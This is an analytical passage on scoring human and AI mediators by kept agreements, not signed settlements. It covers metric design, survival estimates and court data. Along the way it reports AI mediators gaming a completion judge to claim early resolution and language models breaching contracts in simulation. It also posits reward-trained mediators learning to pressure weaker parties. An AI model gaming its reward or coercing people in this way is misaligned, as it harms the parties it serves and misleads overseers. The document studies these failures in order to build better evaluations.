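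Wei and colleagues found more direct evidence of a problem they call "Short-cut Resolution". Some mediators reached a superficial agreement without dealing with all the parties' claims, because the model that judged completion could mark a dispute resolved too early. In one pair of dialogues, the mediator that finished in fewer turns scored better on the usual measure of efficiency but left claims unresolved. If a tenant wanted both her deposit and a reference for her next landlord, a mediator could earn the full reward for a deal that covered only the deposit, leaving her with a reason to reopen the dispute.

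Stopping early is different from pressing someone to accept. None of the study's four measures records threats, deadlines or repeated advice, or shows whether one party gave up more than the other. The finding that a program can exploit a reward for agreement is good reason to look for pressure, but it doesn't show that reward training makes a mediator coercive.

Researchers could look for learned pressure by classifying the mediator's messages before and after reward training. Hale and Gratch already used a language model to sort messages into categories such as suggestions of action, proposed trade-offs and comments on time. If comments on time became more frequent after training, and changed from neutral reminders to warnings, that would be evidence of learned pressure.

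Their experiment also measured each side's gains separately, which helps detect favoritism. As the two sides' priorities diverged, leaving more room for trades, sellers did better with the AI mediator than with a human one. The estimate for buyers was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. These results show no sign that the AI reached deals at one side's expense, but they can't rule out favoritism in individual disputes. The buyer was also a program, which may have been easier to persuade than a person.

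### Running a simulation past the signature

These tests differ in many ways, but they all stop at the agreement or earlier.

| Test | Parties | Main outcomes scored | Where the test ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robots in the Middle* | None, written disputes only | Ratings of interventions and messages | The mediator's message |
| *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* | 38 students | Trust, confidence and preparedness | The preparatory talk |
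| Hale and Gratch | 164 people, each against an AI buyer | Walk-aways, points and emotion | A deal or a walk-away |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated | Change in consensus, speed and quality of interventions | The end of the talks |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated | Acceptance, satisfaction, consensus and predicted litigation | The parties' answer to the final solution |
| *SoCRATES* | Simulated | Consensus compared with no mediator, timing and effect of interventions | The end of the talks |
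| Wei and colleagues | Simulated | Resolved disputes, turns and change in stance | A judged resolution or the twentieth turn |

A test that ends when simulated parties accept a settlement can't show whether they would comply with it. The landlord in the earlier example has $250 a month to spare, so he can afford four instalments of $200 but not two of $400. A simulated landlord might accept either schedule, and the test would count both as successes. To tell them apart, the simulation would have to give him an income, move forward month by month and let him decide whether to pay. To test the effect of fading incentives, it would also have to let the mediator's threats or rewards lapse while the agreement was still in force.

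Asking a simulated landlord whether he intends to pay is a poor substitute for measuring compliance. Even real parties in Maryland rated their own compliance much higher than the other side's.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) describes ContractSim, a simulation that continues after the contract is signed but has no mediator. Two language models, one as supplier and one as customer, negotiate a catering contract in ordinary English. They then carry it out over alternating weeks of payment and production, while prices change, stock spoils and deliveries go missing.

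The researchers translate each contract into a condition that a run of the simulation either meets or breaks. They treat a strategy as compliant if it would meet the condition with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small, so an occasional delivery spoiled by bad luck need not count as a breach. They also built computer players to compare the models with. One keeps the contract as profitably as it can, another exploits a partner who keeps it, and a third keeps it until the partner breaks it.

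Language models that faced a cooperative partner broke the contract in 16% to 90% of episodes. They broke it about as often when it was easier to keep, which suggests that they were unwilling rather than unable to keep it. Instructions not to break the contract, or institutional incentives to keep it, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, although the models earned considerably less. This resembles evidence from civil wars that benefits conditional on compliance help a settlement last.

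In one environment with a lot of uncertainty, only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. The models rarely included terms for what would happen if something went wrong unless the researchers prompted them to. A mediator could do the same by asking, before anyone signs, who bears the cost of a lost delivery.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies enforcement with a bargaining task in which language models write and sign contracts, ranging from formal code-like terms to ordinary language. The contract shows an outside authority what the parties agreed to, so that it can intervene correctly. This is closer to a court-enforceable settlement than to a ceasefire. The models did poorly when their positions were unequal, which is also when a human party is easiest to pressure.

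A researcher could add a mediator to a simulation like ContractSim, randomly assign it to urge, threaten or only ask questions, and count the breaches that follow. This would test how well settlements between AI agents hold up, which matters if such agents come to make contracts for their owners, but it would be much weaker evidence about people. A few sentences of instruction cut the breach rate dramatically in ContractSim, so the rate depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the models. A simulated landlord might default after being pressed only because his instructions describe him as resentful.

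Simulated parties would be more credible if they reproduced what real parties did. Researchers could give them the Maine small claims cases and see whether individual defendants paid in full about twice as often after mediation as after a trial. But McEwen and Maiman's results may be in the language models' training data, so a match could come from memorization. Unpublished court records would make a better test. Researchers would also have to choose which court to imitate, since there was almost no such gap in the Boston courts.

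## How to score a mediator on agreements kept

Most courts, like the tests of AI mediators, measure outcomes only up to the point when the parties sign. The Southern District of New York, the federal court that covers Manhattan, reports a settlement rate of 62% for the cases it sent to mediation in 2023 and 63% for those it sent in 2024. *The Effectiveness of Court Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases*, a review of earlier research, found that virtually all studies examined the settlement rate, and most put it between 47% and 78%.

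Edwards (2013), in *Renovating the Multi-Door Courthouse*, defends this practice by arguing that settlement is a primary goal of any dispute resolution system. A footnote in the same article weakens his case by citing community mediation research in which success in the session did not predict later compliance. If that is right, a court can't assume that signed agreements are kept and has to count the kept ones separately.

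Chinese courts have set targets for settlement, and their judges often act as mediators, so a party who refuses to settle may have the same person decide the case. Wang reports in *People's Congress Representatives Criticize SPC's Mediation Policy* that the share of first-instance civil cases ending in mediation or withdrawal rose from 62% in 2009 to 67% in 2011. Minzner (2011), in *China's Turn Against Law*, describes judges complaining that they had to pressure parties to settle in order to meet their quotas. *Understanding China's Court Mediation Surge* (2018), based on long fieldwork in one court, found that the court raised its rate in whatever way was easiest, which undermined the purpose of the target. These sources don't show how many of the extra settlements failed, but they do show that people scored on signed settlements will focus on getting signatures.

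### Three scores for the same mediator

Suppose a mediator handles $N$ disputes, $S$ of them end in agreement, and the parties are still honouring $K$ of those agreements at a stated date. There are three obvious scores:

$$\text{agreements per dispute}=\frac{S}{N},\qquad \text{kept agreements per agreement}=\frac{K}{S},\qquad \text{kept agreements per dispute}=\frac{K}{N}.$$

The third is the product of the other two. In an invented example, mediators A and B each handle 100 similar disputes, but only B presses the parties.

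| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 50 | 80 |
| Agreements kept for a year | 45 | 48 |
| Agreements per dispute | 50% | **80%** |
| Kept agreements per agreement | **90%** | 60% |
| Kept agreements per dispute | 45% | **48%** |

The first score leaves out B's 32 broken agreements. The second leaves out the disputes that A failed to settle, so a mediator could get a perfect result by settling one easy dispute out of a hundred. The third counts every dispute and every broken agreement, so it is the best starting point, but B's lead on it is tiny compared with the margin of error, which is about 14 percentage points either way with 100 disputes each. A researcher would need more than 4,000 disputes for each mediator to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

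The third score also treats a broken agreement as no worse than no agreement. If a kept agreement is worth 1 and a broken one costs $c$, A scores $45-5c$ and B scores $48-32c$. A comes out ahead when

$$45-5c>48-32c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c>\tfrac{3}{27}\approx 0.11.$$

A therefore wins if a broken agreement does even an eighth as much harm as a kept one does good.

The threshold is low because only 3 of B's 30 extra agreements held, assuming the 45 that held under A would also have held under B. More generally, if a share $h$ of extra agreements holds, pressing for them is worthwhile only when $h$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is one in ten at $c=0.11$, a third at $c=0.5$ and half at $c=1$.

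The same totals could have another explanation, and they can't show which is right. B's pressure may have spoiled some agreements that would otherwise have lasted, so that 40 of the 50 ordinary settlements held and 8 of the 30 marginal ones did. In that case, a mediator who pressed only the parties in the 30 marginal disputes would have ended with 53 kept agreements, more than either A or B.

Choosing $c$ requires a judgment about the harm of a breach, which varies a lot. A tenant whose landlord defaults on an $800 settlement has lost some weeks and may need another morning in court, but she can usually still enforce the debt. Rebels who have handed in their weapons before the government breaks the agreement may lose everything. A ceasefire that collapses after three years has still prevented three years of fighting, so its $c$ could be negative. Whoever designs the score should choose $c$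 before seeing the results, since a small change can decide which mediator ranks first.

### Disputes that never settled

Kept agreements per dispute gives no credit for a dispute that ends well without an agreement. In a small claims court, parties who fail to settle go to trial, and many of the losing defendants pay. Suppose half of the unsettled disputes end with the defendant paying in full. That adds 25 paid debts from A's 50 unsettled disputes and 10 from B's 20, so the money is paid in 70 of A's disputes and 58 of B's.

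This reverses the third score, and would do so even if only 11% of tried defendants paid. It leaves out whatever the court later collects on B's broken agreements. It also leaves out the cost of 30 extra trials, and avoiding that cost may be the court's main reason for wanting mediation. Still, a court deciding whether its mediators should press harder needs to know what happened in all 100 disputes. Judging mediation in wars also requires looking at every dispute, because some adversaries stay at peace without signing anything.

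### Agreements that drop out of sight

A researcher who follows agreements for a year will lose track of some of them. Suppose 5 of 50 agreements fail by month six. She then loses contact with 15 of the 45 survivors, and 6 of the remaining 30 fail by month twelve. The share of agreements kept for the full year depends on what she assumes about the missing 15.

| Treatment of the 15 lost agreements | Share kept at twelve months |
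|---|---|
| All of them held | 39 of 50, or 78% |
| They failed at the same rate as the other 30 | 72% |
| Left out of the calculation | 24 of 35, or 69% |
| All of them failed | 24 of 50, or 48% |

The 72% comes from multiplying the survival shares for the two periods, as with the hazard rates in the first section:

$$\frac{45}{50}\times\frac{24}{30}=0.90\times 0.80=0.72.$$

This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each lost agreement until the researcher loses track of it. Leaving those agreements out altogether makes the figure too low, because it discards 15 that survived the first six months and keeps all 5 that didn't.

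If these 50 agreements came from 100 disputes, counting the lost ones as kept would raise the number of kept agreements from 36 to 39 per 100 disputes. That increase is as large as B's lead over A, and a mediator could get it just by keeping worse records.

The 72% estimate is fair only if the agreements the researcher lost track of resemble the others, and they may not. A debtor who has stopped paying has a reason to stop answering the phone, and a creditor who has given up may not want to discuss it. If the lost agreements failed at 40% between months six and twelve, instead of 20%, overall survival would be 66%. The researcher could check by picking five of the lost cases at random and making a serious effort to find them.

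Many agreements will lack a full record only because the parties signed them recently. An agreement signed in March has a seven-month record in October. The same calculation works for these, and its assumption is safer because nobody chose to drop out. The assumption becomes doubtful if the mediator has since changed her methods, because only the recent agreements were reached using the new ones.

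### How long to wait

The sensible time to check whether a debt settlement was kept is soon after the last payment falls due. If a landlord owes four monthly instalments of $200, a check in month two can find at most two missed payments, and a check after four years will add nothing to one made just after the fourth payment was due. Custody arrangements and peace agreements have no last instalment, so it is harder to choose when to check them.

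Scoring at an early date tends to favor a mediator who presses. Suppose that all 50 of A's agreements and 72 of B's still held after three months. B would lead by 22 agreements per hundred disputes then, but by only 3 at the end of the year. If threats and rewards fade, she could be behind by the end of the second year. But a late score also reflects events that no mediator could have prevented, such as a lost job or a change of government, and a court that waits five years is scoring how its mediators worked five years ago. Reporting the survival function at several dates, fixed in advance, avoids having to pick one.

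North Dakota's courts use a three-year window to track reopened cases in their family mediation programme, which is compulsory when parents contest parenting time or responsibility in a new case. North Dakota Courts' *Studies find high participant satisfaction, declining settlement rate with mediation program* (2024) reports that before the programme began in 2008, parents reopened 27% of cases within three years, compared with 18% in a 2013 study and 17% in a 2022 review. The settlement rate meanwhile fell from a historical average of 74% to 71%.

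The programme did slightly worse on agreements per dispute. If the reopening rates apply equally to cases that settled, kept agreements per dispute hardly changed, from about 61% with the earlier figures to 59% with the later ones. The fall in the reopening rate from 27% to 18% is weaker evidence that mediation helped, because other things may have changed between the two periods. Since 2020 the courts have also let parents request fast mediation without filing a motion, so a few disputes that would once have reopened a case are no longer counted. The programme had accepted only 152 such cases by late 2024, too few to matter much.

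Peace researchers have the most detailed records. Joshi, Quinn and Regan (2015), in *Annualized implementation data on comprehensive intrastate peace accords, 1989–2012*, tracked 51 kinds of provision in 34 agreements, year by year, for up to ten years after signing. With a record like this, a scorer can distinguish a government that demobilised its militias but never held the promised elections from one that did neither, which isn't possible with a count of renewed wars. Colombia's 2016 agreement made this project, the Peace Accords Matrix, part of the settlement. According to CSRF, an online library on conflict in South Sudan, the agreement gives the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame primary responsibility for technical verification and monitoring, which the institute carries out through the Matrix.

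These data cover only signed agreements, so a researcher can use them to calculate the share of agreements that were kept, but not the share of disputes that ended in a kept agreement. To score mediators, the researcher would have to add data on the talks that failed and on how hard each mediator pushed.

### Early signs of failure

A court that has to wait a year for results will want earlier warning signs. The simplest is a missed first payment, which is itself a failure to comply as well as a predictor of further failures. A clerk could also compare each instalment with what the debtor has left after rent and flag plans that look impossible to meet.

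Settlement terms can also change when the settlement rate doesn't. RSI found that when New Hampshire's rental assistance ran out, the state's eviction mediation programme reached agreements about as often as before, but the share that let the tenant stay fell from 62% to 31%. RSI also warns that tenants without such help may come under pressure to accept payment plans they later can't meet.

Courts could also score mediators on perceived coercion, which a survey can measure on the day of the mediation. But without a direct test of whether parties who feel pushed default more often, a court that penalised mediators for perceived coercion would be relying on a theory.

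Even a good predictor of whether parties will keep an agreement can stop working once a mediator's pay or training depends on it. A mediator who knows that the parties will fill in a form about pressure can coax them into reporting little of it. Asking them by telephone a few days later, without the mediator present, would make that harder. The score should also include whether the parties kept the agreement, so that the court notices when the predictor stops matching the outcome.

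### Mediators with different cases

In a superior court in Cobb County, Georgia, Edwards found that one of the busiest mediators settled 39% of his cases and another settled 77% of hers. Most parties choose their own mediator, so the first mediator may attract harder disputes. Edwards adjusted for the type and complexity of the cases and still found that the mediator mattered. But he also found that each extra notice the court had to send to arrange a session lowered the chance of settlement by about 1.5%, which suggests that some parties arrive unwilling to settle for reasons that the type of case doesn't capture.

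Kenya's judiciary has the most developed method of adjustment, which it borrowed from research that rates teachers by their pupils' progress. The country sends many civil cases to court-appointed mediators before trial. Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *SMaRT*, used 30,633 of these cases to estimate each mediator's "value added". They first predicted the chance of agreement in each case from its type, the court, the period and how it came to mediation. They then averaged the gap between prediction and result over mediator $j$'s cases, which gives $\bar r_j$, and shrank it towards zero:

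$$\hat\mu_j=\lambda_j\,\bar r_j,\qquad \lambda_j=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+h_j}.$$

Here $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the variance of true skill among mediators, and $h_j$ is the amount of noise in the average, which falls as the mediator handles more cases. A mediator one standard deviation better than average is estimated to raise the chance of agreement by about 11 percentage points.

Shrinkage matters because most mediators handle few cases. The Kenyan average is about 15. If the noise in a single case has a variance of 0.24 and a mediator's skill stays constant, $\lambda$ is about 0.43 after 15 cases. A mediator who settled 20 more cases per hundred than predicted would then be credited with only about 9 of them, compared with nearly 18 after 150 cases. A kept-agreement score would need at least as much caution and would be too noisy to use for most individual mediators. It suits whole programmes,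 or an AI mediator that handles thousands of disputes.

The Kenyan judiciary then tested whether mediators' value added predicts their results in new cases. Deeb (2023) registered the trial as *Mediator Value Added and the Matching of Mediators to Court Cases* and planned to split at least 300 new cases at random between mediators with high and low scores. Lu reports in *A Justice System's Leap from Records to Results* that the two groups reached agreement at similar rates, but the high-scoring mediators closed cases 15% faster.

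This result is disappointing for the adjustment. If the scores had captured skill perfectly, and skill varied as much as Farabi and colleagues estimate, the higher-scoring half of mediators should have settled roughly 18 more cases per hundred than the other half. With 300 cases, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the trial could easily have missed a gap half that size but probably not the full one. Some of what looked like skill in the old records may have been luck, or easier cases that the model did not adjust for.

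Farabi and colleagues designed an algorithm that assigns cases to mediators partly by their scores. In simulations, up to 62% of cases reached agreement when the algorithm knew every mediator's true value added, compared with 47% when each case went to the least busy mediator. When the algorithm had to learn from six years of records, as it would in practice, its best version reached 49%. They generated the simulated outcomes from the value-added estimates, so the simulations can't show that those estimates are right.

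Both the algorithm and the trial count a case as a success when the parties agree. If pressure gets more parties to sign, such an algorithm will send more disputes to mediators who use it. The judiciary could keep the same formula but score a case 1 if the parties agreed and were still honouring the agreement a year later, and 0 otherwise.

Randomly assigning disputes to mediators handles hard cases better than adjusting for difficulty does. The Kenyan trial shows that a court can do this with its ordinary caseload, and it is even easier with an AI mediator. But random assignment makes only the disputes comparable, not the agreements. B's 80 agreements still include 30 marginal settlements, so the fair comparison is per dispute.

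### Training on an outcome that comes a year late

An AI mediator rewarded for kept agreements would get feedback slowly. If a program handles 1,000 disputes a month and measures compliance after a year, it will conduct about 12,000 mediations before the first result comes in. If a mediation has forty messages, it is also hard to tell from one result which of them caused it.

*RELACE* (2026) proposes a method for dividing credit among the steps of a long task when the only reward comes at the end. After each attempt, the training procedure adds the final outcome to the information the model had at each step, then compares how likely the model is to take the same action with and without the outcome included. In a mediation that ended in default, the method could single out a warning such as "this offer ends at noon" as a step that fits the bad outcome unusually well. But the comparison depends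 on the associations the model has learned between actions and defaults, which may be wrong if its training included no real defaults.

Replaying the same situation gives firmer evidence. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) does this with simulated businesses, where an owner's decisions may take weeks to show results. The researchers restore a business to its exact state on a chosen morning, then let four versions of an agent continue from there with the same random events. They trained on four businesses and kept another for a single final test.

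A simulated mediation could use the same technique. The experimenter would return to the moment before the mediator issued her deadline, run the dispute forward with and without it, and have the landlord lose the same job in month three both times. Any difference in payment would come from the deadline. This works only in simulation, so the experimenter would still have to correct the training with real outcomes as they arrive.

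### Bad agreements that last

A settlement can last because the weaker party can't afford to contest it. A tenant pressed into accepting $300 of her $1,200 deposit may later learn that she would probably have won the full amount. If returning to court would cost her another day's wages, she will probably do nothing, and the settlement will count as a success on every measure of durability.

A mediator who learned only from whether agreements were kept might therefore press the weaker party harder. The incentive is even clearer in eviction cases. A tenant who agrees to move out will probably do so, because the landlord can have her removed, while a tenant who agrees to a payment plan may miss a month. A mediator could raise the score by steering tenants towards leaving.

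Durability scores need a separate check on fairness. A court could take a random sample of settlements, have a judge who doesn't know the terms estimate what each side would have got at trial, and compare the estimates with the settlements. It could also report the gap separately for tenants and landlords, or for people with and without lawyers. Settling for somewhat less than a judge would award is not in itself unfair, because the tenant avoids the risk of losing, but it is a warning sign if a mediator's tenants always give up three-quarters of their claims.

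Enforcement can also hide bad consent. Two mediators who behave identically will score differently if one works where bailiffs collect promptly. *An Uphill Battle*, an article on judicial reform in China, lists an "actual enforcement rate" among the figures courts there track, alongside the mediation settlement rate. A high enforcement rate benefits creditors, but it does not measure whether debtors accepted the terms. Wissler's rule in Boston, counting only money paid before the plaintiff took further action, removes part of the problem, and comparing mediators within one court removes most of the rest.

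Enforcement should not be removed from the score after a civil war, because a mediator who persuaded a neighbouring government to send monitors is partly responsible for the peace they keep. The score should instead reflect whether the agreement provided for its own enforcement or depended on outsiders who arrived later.

Mediators can also raise their scores by turning away hard cases. Suppose 60% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones end in agreements that are kept. A mediator who takes 50 of each produces 40 kept agreements and scores 40%. If she refuses the hard ones, her score rises to 60%, but she produces 10 fewer kept agreements. China Justice Observer's *Performance Appraisal System in Chinese Courts* describes a similar practice, in which courts refused new cases towards the end of the year to raise their share of closed cases.

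Dividing by all the disputes referred to her, including those she refused, would lower her score from 40% to 30%. This can be unfair to the mediator. North Dakota's fast mediation scheme settles 63% of the cases it accepts but only about 31% of those referred to it, mainly because the other parent often declines to take part. A mediator also has good reason to refuse when one party is afraid of the other. A court could leave out disputes where a party declined, keep those the mediator refused, and have someone else review her reasons.
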